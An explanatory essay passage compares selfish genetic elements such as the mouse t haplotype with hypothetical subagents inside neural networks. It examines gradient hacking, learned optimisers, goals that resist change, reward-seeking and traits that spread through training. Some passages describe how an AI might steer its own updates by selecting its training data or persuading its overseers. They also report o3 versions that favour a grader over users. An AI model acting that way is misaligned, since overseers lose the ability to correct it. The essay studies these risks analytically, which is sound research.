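The *t* haplotype, a variant of a large part of mouse chromosome 17, is one of the best-studied drivers. In a male with one copy, it impairs the tails of sperm that lack it, so about 90% of his offspring inherit it. Females with one copy pass it to the usual half of their offspring. Embryos with two copies die, and *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrink from seven pups to four when both parents are carriers.

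Only male carriers pass the *t* haplotype to more than half of their offspring, so the calculation has to average over the sexes. The number of new carriers per carrier is 0.9 times a male carrier's relative number of offspring plus 0.5 times a female carrier's.

| Cost to carriers | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.40 |
| Males have 40% fewer offspring | 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04 |
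| Both sexes have 40% fewer offspring | 0.54 + 0.3 = 0.84 |

When the *t* haplotype is rare, its carriers nearly always mate with non-carriers and have full litters, so the first row applies. As it becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often and lose more embryos. *Ancient gene drives* describes how losses like these can hold a driver at a stable frequency.

Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, calculated that 66% of newborn mice should carry the gene drive if each female mates with only one male. In the population they followed for four and a half years, only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns carried it.

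Manser and colleagues attribute the difference to females that mate with several males. In an earlier laboratory experiment, male carriers competing with a normal male fathered only about 11% of the pups, rather than an equal 50%. Manser and colleagues estimate that females mated with more than one male for 61% of litters. If two males competed for each of those litters, a carrier would have about 53% as many offspring as a normal male. The sum is then 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.5 = 0.98, so the *t* haplotype slowly declines.

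Their fuller model predicts that the *t* haplotype will die out if more than 58% of litters involve several males. The plausible range for that threshold is 52% to 74%, so the margin is narrow, but the haplotype did become rarer during the study. It gains its advantage within a male by causing damage that makes him less able to compete with other males.

### Suppression by other genes

Most genes in the animal lose when a driver spreads, because it reduces the animal's offspring and they don't share its transmission advantage. A variant elsewhere in the genome that blocks the driver, called a suppressor, can therefore spread. Suppose blocking the driver in the earlier example reduces an animal's offspring by 10%. Carriers of the driver that have the suppressor then lose 10% of their offspring instead of 40%, so the suppressor becomes more common. The driver reaches only half of the offspring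 of animals with the suppressor, and its figure in those animals falls to 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", in which the many genes that lose from a driver outnumber the few that gain. Scott and West modelled this conflict for genes that spread by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A suppressor spreads when it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. If the suppressor acts only when the distorting gene is present, that gene then disappears. A distorter that reduces fitness by only 5% would escape a suppressor that reduces it by 10%, but it would also do little harm. Natural selection tends to strengthen weak distorters, which makes suppressors more likely to spread against them.

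Suppression of these genes can be common in fruit flies. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) studied a driver that kills sperm carrying a particular DNA sequence. Without suppressors, all of a male carrier's offspring inherited the version they used. Of 88 strains with the vulnerable sequence, 74 had genetic factors that reduced that share to below 90%. Male carriers with one strong suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it.

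With that suppressor, the driver typically reached about 55% of the 225 offspring, or roughly 124, so it left more copies than when it was unsuppressed and reached all 104. Each male had two females and several days to mate, so dead sperm may have reduced the number of offspring more than they would in the wild. Even so, a driver can leave fewer copies by taking a larger share if doing so reduces the total number of offspring enough.

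A suppressor can evolve from a copy of the driver. In a related fruit fly, a gene on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80% of the offspring are daughters. Presgraves and colleagues describe a modified copy of this gene on another chromosome. The copy produces small RNAs that silence the original and restore an equal sex ratio.

However, suppression is not guaranteed, and biologists know of no suppressor for the *t* haplotype despite extensive searches. Some genes also gain from a driver because they sit close to it on the chromosome and reach the same offspring. Reversed segments of DNA can keep such a group together by preventing recombination, and the *t* haplotype has five such segments. The lack of recombination also makes it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations from the group.

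### Drive compared with shirking

A driver has its own payoff and harms the organism, but it doesn't shirk. When it kills rival sperm, it is doing harm rather than neglecting a useful task, and it saves no effort. It resembles a partner who sabotages a colleague to get a larger share of the business.

Mitochondria come closer to shirking. These small bodies release energy from food inside cells, where they multiply and carry their own DNA. Suppose one of a cell's 100 mitochondria is a variant that produces no energy and, as a result, copies itself 10% faster. The cell at first loses only 1% of its energy, while the variant gets the full benefit of faster copying. The cell weakens as the variant's copies replace the other mitochondria.

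This example meets all four conditions for moral hazard. The variant's payoff is its number of copies within the cell, and producing energy lowers that payoff because it slows copying. Selection among cells acts on their total energy and cannot single out the idle mitochondrion. The cell would do better if copying depended on the energy each mitochondrion produced.

### Genes and circuits

Several writers on AI safety have compared such genes with parts of neural networks. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, 2020) compares "greedy genes" with a hypothetical pattern in gradient descent. In both cases, an imperfect search favours something that steers the search, which can start a feedback loop. Wentworth's example is a gene that produces more and more males until the species dies out. A reader objected that selection should increasingly oppose such a gene as females become scarce. The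 gene can still spread if it sits on the Y chromosome, because only sons inherit it.

Later writers compare meiotic drive with gradient hacking, the hypothetical case in which part of a network steers its own training. In one version, a circuit persists because it somehow resists updates, just as a driving gene persists because it interferes with meiosis.

A driver gains its advantage by taking a larger share of the copies passed to the next generation, and gradient descent has no equivalent step. It changes every weight according to that weight's effect on the common loss instead of copying successful weights, so a circuit has no share to increase at the network's expense. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that a circuit cannot avoid updates if derivatives can pass through it.

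Suppose a circuit produces a signal *u*, and a later weight *v* multiplies that signal before it reaches the output. The correct contribution is 0, so the squared error is (*uv*)². If *u* is 2 and *v* is 1, the loss is 4, and its derivatives with respect to *u* and *v* are 4 and 8. With a learning rate of 0.05, *u* falls to 1.8 and *v* to 0.6, which lowers the loss to about 1.17. The same training step weakens both the harmful signal and its connection to the output.

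Genetic algorithms, which copy and mutate whole candidate solutions, offer less protection against harmful circuits than gradient descent does. Suppose one network contains a circuit that raises its score by 10 and another circuit that lowers it by 3, while a second network contains only a circuit that raises its score by 5. An algorithm that keeps the higher-scoring network keeps the harmful circuit too. Gradient descent would strengthen the useful circuit and weaken the harmful one in the same step, so it does not need anything like recombination to separate their effects.

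The best reply is that a circuit might resist updates because other parts of the network depend on it. If one circuit wrongly adds 3 to the output and another has learned to subtract 3, changing either alone would increase the loss, so both can persist. But together they do no harm on the training data, and each persists only because changing it alone would make the network worse. A driving gene, by contrast, can spread from a single copy while making its carriers worse off in every generation.

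Such a pair of circuits may leave the network in a poor local optimum, like the three weights stuck at zero. A reader of Wentworth's essay asked how the self-reinforcing patterns it describes differ from ordinary local optima. Wentworth answered that the patterns compete to steer the search, so the search selects the ones that steer it best, but could not say what conditions would produce such patterns.

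The comparison is more useful where training does provide a separate way to persist, as in *Economy of Minds*, in which agents reproduce once they become rich. Conjecture also makes an exception for training in which a model's outputs influence its later training data.

For example, a model might write answers, and a program might select some of them for the next round of training. If 10% of the answers contain a certain phrase and the program keeps those answers twice as often as others, the phrase will appear in 18% of the new data. The phrase can spread this way without making the answers any better, even though gradient descent still adjusts every weight to lower the common loss on the selected data.

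## Learned subagents with objectives of their own

A phrase that spreads through training data has no aims, and neither does a gene. If a network contained a part that did pursue an objective, serving the whole could be a burden to that part, as effort is to a worker.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this idea its best-known form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They pointed out that training, which is a search for good weights, can produce a network that does its own searching. A network trained on mazes might learn habits, such as turning back at dead ends, or it might learn to compare routes and choose the best one, which would make it a learned optimiser. A learned optimiser needs a criterion for choosing, and training does not guarantee that this criterion matches the loss. If every exit in the training mazes is a green door, a network that looks for exits and one that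 looks for green things will choose the same routes and have the same loss.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "learned optimiser" for the entire network, not for a smaller agent inside it. A team needs several members, so moral hazard would also require subagents, which are separate parts of one network that each pursue an objective. A subagent engaged in gradient hacking would steer its own training to preserve its objective.

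A subagent's objective would differ from the payoff of a Forward-Forward layer or an auction module. A layer's own loss determines how its weights change. A subagent would pursue its objective while the network runs, but training would still change its weights according to the shared loss. If part of the maze network sought green things, finding more of them would not by itself strengthen that part. To play the role that self-interest plays for a worker, the objective would have to affect the weight updates as well as the network's actions.

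### Goals that bargain with one another

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents. Ngo starts by asking what happens to an AI's goals as it becomes more intelligent. An agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would not serve them. But its concepts change as it learns, so old goals may stop making sense. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven do not exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

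To describe how an agent balances these pressures, Ngo makes three assumptions:

1. Each goal acts like a subagent that pursues its own interests and is aware of its situation. It may, for example, have a sense of self-preservation.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others develop.
3. Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

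Under these assumptions, a simple goal can keep its influence after other goals have become much more sophisticated, because it secured that influence early. Ngo compares this to the way childhood goals affect an adult.

Ngo calls the picture "speculative and vague" and raises objections to each assumption. Researchers still debate whether AI systems are aware of their own situation, so awareness in a subagent is even more speculative. Ngo finds such awareness plausible in high-level subagents, such as one that corresponds to a broad worldview, but less and less plausible at lower levels. The weights, layers and branches of a network are far below a worldview, so Ngo's concession does not cover most of the components that researchers have described as loafing or lazy.

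An objection to the second assumption is that gradient descent updates a network without its consent. Ngo replies that, in the long term, AI systems may influence how they are updated. They may select or create their own training data, affect which actions they explore, or persuade the people in charge. A subagent could do these things only by changing the behaviour of the whole network, which training also evaluates.

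The third assumption requires something that makes agreements binding. An agent may face heavy pressure to break a commitment made by an earlier, less informed version of itself. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks such commitments can expect its successors to break its own, which might support a habit of keeping commitments, but leaves the question open.

According to Ngo, human oversight might change the balance of influence among subagents even if the AI as a whole could evade that oversight. A subagent that shared human aims could gain influence because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never did. In Holmström's terms, its presence would make the other subagents' actions less hidden.

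A reader of the essay objected that it never explains what a goal is. Without that explanation, the proposal is hard to test on a network, because it does not specify which weights or activities would count as one subagent.

### What gradient descent does to a harmful part

In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the main argument against subagents that influence their own updates. Millidge asks whether a part that worked against the loss could form or survive in a network that learns from fixed, independent examples, and concludes that this would be extremely hard, and probably impossible under ideal gradient descent. Part of the evidence is informal. Millidge reports failed attempts to build such a part by hand, but allows that the failures may reflect a lack of ingenuity.

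Gradient descent updates every weight at once. Suppose a harmful part of the network affects the output through four weights in a row. The first connects the input to the part, the second is inside the part, the third carries the part's signal out, and the fourth determines how strongly the rest of the network responds. When the input is 1, the part adds the product of the four weights to the output, but it should add 0.

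If all four weights are 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers each to 0.9 and the squared error from 1 to 0.43. Even if three of the weights were fixed at 1, training would still shrink the fourth, and the squared error would be below 0.01 after 22 steps.

Gradient descent also moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a very small step of a given length. An algorithm that instead accepts any improvement can keep a harmful part because it arrived with a useful one, as in the genetic algorithm example.

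Gradient updates also lack memory. Each update depends on the present derivatives, so a part can't benefit from having helped earlier, or raise the loss now in return for lowering it later. If a change would raise the loss by 1 now and make a reduction of 5 possible a thousand steps later, the gradient includes only the increase. People in a firm can make such bargains, and a manager may keep an employee on through a bad year because of earlier good ones.

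Most large networks do train with some memory, because Adam and similar algorithms keep running averages of past derivatives. But these averages only record how the loss has responded to each weight, not benefits that might come later, so they make a bargain no more possible than it is under plain gradient descent.

Finally, a subagent can't protect its weights by threatening to raise the loss if they are changed, because the derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change. If raising a weight very slightly increases a smooth loss, lowering it very slightly decreases the loss at the same rate. A sharp rise in the loss further away does not alter the slope at the current weights, so training may step into it, and later updates then reduce the loss.

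The argument covers parts that raise the training loss, but not a part whose objective agrees with the loss on every training example, like the one that seeks green doors. Training has no error to correct in that case, and the difference appears only when the exit is behind a red door. The network may then fail badly, but the part did not shirk, because it did everything the training objective required.

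### Where real training departs from the ideal

Millidge also lists ways in which real training falls short of this ideal. They bear on different questions about moral hazard.

| Departure | Effect on credit | Question it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped gradients | A very large derivative produces only a limited step | Does the whole do worse than with full credit? |
| Averaging over a batch | Opposite effects on different examples cancel | Is the part's contribution hidden? |
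| Flat regions of the loss | The derivative is tiny even where a larger change would help | Is the part's contribution hidden? |
| Links without derivatives | Backpropagation can't pass through them | Is the part's contribution hidden? |
| Reinforcement learning | Credit is noisy, and the model's outputs affect its later data | Is the part's contribution hidden, and does it have a payoff of its own? |

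Engineers clip gradients to keep training stable. If they cap the gradient's size at 1 and its actual size is 100, the step is 1% as large as it would be without clipping. The direction is still right, so the network reduces the harm more slowly and ends up worse only if training stops too soon. Flat regions of the loss also delay correction. In both cases, the usual remedy is a better optimiser or more steps. The essay argues that optimisers that account for curvature would make networks more capable and safer, because a harmful part could not persist for long in a flat region.

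Averaging can also hide a weight's effects on individual examples. If increasing a weight raises the loss on one example at a rate of 3 and lowers it on another at the same rate, the average derivative is zero and the weight doesn't change. But the training objective is also an average over examples, so by that measure the weight does no net harm. According to the essay, this is the hardest of the departures to monitor. Engineers can find the others without understanding any circuit, because they know which gradients they clip and which links lack derivatives, and they can estimate the curvature of the loss.

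A link without derivatives keeps the shared loss's gradient from reaching any part behind it. Such a part can't learn an objective from that gradient, so any objective it has must come from earlier training or another signal. If that signal is a separate loss, as in a Forward-Forward layer, the part also has its own payoff.

Reinforcement learning is the most serious exception. Its credit assignment is noisy, as it is for agents that share one reward, though noise alone does not favour idleness. More importantly, the model's actions help determine what data it learns from next. A part of the model could then persist because of its effect on that data, much as a phrase can spread when a program selects answers that contain it. This is the kind of influence Ngo has in mind.

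The five departures, which include clipped gradients and flat regions, explain how a harmful part might last longer than it should. None of them gives a useful part an incentive to do less, which could come only from an objective that competes with the task.

### Which system adapts

A test for whether a part has an objective must not assume that it has one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

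Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the mouse's chances of finding it are reversed, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

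The full test also separates objectives from means. The experimenter changes one feature of the situation, holds the rest fixed and watches whether the choice changes. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. The experimenter can also cut a choice off from all its effects. If the system still responds to the changes, it was not responding for the sake of those effects.

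An existing thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because its weights are frozen after training.

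The same experiment is possible with a circuit. Suppose a circuit in the maze network sends a signal that makes the network turn right, and an engineer reverses a later weight so that the signal makes it turn left. With the weights frozen, a simple circuit sends the same signal as before, and the network walks into walls. If training resumes, the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the shared loss until the network turns the correct way again.

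This does not mean that a system's parts can never count as separate agents. Kenton and colleagues examine the actor–critic method, in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's objective is to make that estimate accurate, which they write as

−(*R* − *Y*)²,

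where *R* is the actual reward and *Y* is the estimate.

Suppose going left earns 4 and going right earns 7, but the critic estimates 6 for left and 5 for right. The actor goes left, and the critic's squared error is 4. Training lowers the estimate for left toward 4, and once it falls below 5 the actor switches to right. The two parts adapt to different quantities, and the test correctly finds two agents. Each has its own payoff, but neither bears a cost it could reduce by doing less.

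When several decisions serve one objective, the procedure assigns them all to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error in their example of a human and a robot that share a goal, and hope that later work will correct it. Treating the weights of an ordinary network as a single agent is more reasonable, since one optimiser adapts all of them to one loss.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. A model with fewer variables can accurately represent an actor and a critic as one agent that chooses actions to obtain reward. A test for subagents therefore has to include the signals that a part sends and their effects inside the network. Testing only the network's final outputs could miss a subagent.

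*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and also requires that an agent be able to generate actions toward an objective and represent how its actions lead to outcomes. To qualify, a circuit would need some internal model of what its own signals do. Few of the components in the earlier cases come close to having one. For example, a layer that contributes a small margin has no representation of what a larger margin would achieve.

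Freezing the weights does not always prevent adaptation, though. A network with memory can change its behaviour within a single run, and a language model can respond when told that a button now does the opposite of what it used to do. Such a network, as a whole, could pass the test after training has ended.

### What researchers have found inside networks

There is good evidence that networks can learn to plan without a built-in planner. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in a simulated world called ForageWorld. The agents had to explore, remember patches of food and survive in arenas that differed each time. The training method was model-free, meaning that it adjusts behaviour according to reward without giving the agent a model of the world. The networks still developed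 orderly exploration, memory for several features of each patch and an implicit form of planning.

This supports the idea of a learned optimiser, at least loosely, but the planner is the whole network. It does not show that one part of the network plans toward its own objective while another part plans toward a different one.

Studies of maze-solving networks come closer to showing separate goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for it and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers identified eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly redirect the network to other places by altering these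 channels.

One network can have several goals that take effect in different circumstances. But these goals never competed during training, because going toward the corner also brought the network closer to the cheese. A channel that records the cheese's location supplies that information to the rest of the network. But to count as a subagent under Kenton and colleagues' test, the channel would have to change its signals when their effects changed, even with the weights frozen.

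Language models offer a different kind of candidate subagent. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reason by simulating several perspectives, which question and correct one another. In their training experiments, models rewarded only for accuracy produced more of this conversational behaviour. These perspectives can disagree, and they resemble Ngo's high-level subagents more than any layer or circuit does.

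Yet the disagreement makes a correct answer more likely, because one perspective can object to a faulty step, and the reward goes to the entire answer. The same weights produce every perspective, and each one lasts only as long as the reasoning in which it appears. Even if one simulated character wrote that it would rather not check the arithmetic, training would not reward that character separately for the effort it saved.

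Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the model occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training might affect future models. This finding is about a whole model's reasoning and provides no evidence that a circuit inside the model has aims of its own.

### Why a trait can spread without an objective

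Recent work on reinforcement learning offers simpler explanations than self-promotion for why a pattern becomes steadily more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines which pressures make some traits of a model more common in training. It introduces a framework for measuring those pressures, which researchers had mostly discussed qualitatively, and tests it on several training setups and models.

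One way for a trait to spread is by association. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and the five correct ones earn a reward of 1. A numbered list appears in four of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training copied the rewarded answers and discarded the rest, 80% of the copies would have a numbered list, even though nobody rewarded lists. The Price equation, from population genetics, expresses the change as

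change in trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Here the covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.5, which gives the increase of 0.2.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, and the Price equation matched how its frequency changed during training. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

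A hitchhiking trait can spread without influencing its own updates. It also doesn't lower the reward in this simulation, since it spreads only by accompanying better actions. The trait is more like the harmless idle unit than a gene that reduces its carriers' offspring.

Training can only act on what the model actually does, so credit assignment can't detect what an untried action would have contributed. If no action displays a trait, training can't make that trait more or less common, however well it would have matched the reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about exploration, which determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. This gives some support to Ngo's claim that influence over exploration could affect how goals develop.

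How fast a behaviour spreads is also partly predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on two measurements from before reinforcement learning began: how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. The forecasts use a replicator equation, another tool from population genetics, to track the behaviour's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour.

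In the simplest version, a steady advantage adds the same amount to the log-odds at every step. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% then takes only one and a half times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, but a behaviour that starts at exactly zero never reaches 50%.

The equation's predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs, using one constant fitted to a single training run. The same approach predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The equation predicted well without a term for a behaviour's efforts to preserve itself. Over a third of the variation remains unexplained, but ordinary noise and interactions among behaviours could account for that.

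*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that, in general, training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Such a pattern could deliberately steer training, but it could just as well be a habit that happens to earn reward. In this model, the word "motivation" is used to predict what an AI will do, and does not imply that the AI contains a mechanism shaped like a motivation.

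Reward-seeking is the trait most like self-interest. A reward-seeking model tries to satisfy whatever grades it, even when the grader's preferences differ from the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. A small replication attempt by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

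Variety in training may help to explain such differences. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment only in that environment, but it can reinforce trying to please the grader in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to show that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. But reward-seeking, too, is a trait of the whole network. A reward-seeker also supplies a great deal of effort by the measure that training uses, although its developers may not want the result.

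### Conditions for an apt comparison

A small calculation shows what a learned subagent would need to face moral hazard. Suppose part of a network can devote more or less of its activity to the task, and each extra unit raises the reward by 5 but sets back the part's own objective by 3. The extra work is worthwhile even if the part's objective counts as much as the reward. Let *f* be the fraction of the benefit that the credit signal registers.

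Ordinary training changes the part's work on the task at a rate proportional to 5*f*, which is positive whenever *f* is above zero, so poor credit slows the part's progress but does not reverse it. The cost of 3 would enter the update only if the part could influence its own updates in favour of its objective. If that influence were as strong as the credit signal, the rate would be proportional to 5*f* − 3.

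| Credit for the benefit | Influence over own updates | Change in work on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | +5 |
| Half | None | +2.5 |
| Full | Equal to the credit signal | +2 |
| Half | Equal to the credit signal | −0.5 |

The part does less and less only in the last row, where it is like a partner whose share of the extra output is smaller than the cost of producing it. With these numbers, this happens only when *f* is below 0.6.

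The comparison with a team therefore holds only if a part has its own objective, serving the whole works against that objective, and the part influences its own updates in a way the credit signal doesn't capture. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If derivatives reach the weights through which the part exerts its influence, training will weaken that influence along with any other activity that raises the loss, as it shrank the four weights in a row.

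Researchers could test each condition. They could freeze the weights, change what a part's signals do and see whether the part adapts. If it does, they could check whether better performance on the task hinders whatever the part appears to pursue. They could also compare the actual updates with those that full credit would produce, and look for differences that consistently favour the part's objective.

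Whole language models working in a team could plausibly meet all three conditions. Each can adapt while its weights are frozen, its designers can penalize it for the tokens it writes, and its text can become training data for later versions. A circuit inside one of those models receives no separate penalty, and its signals reach the training data only through the text the whole model writes.
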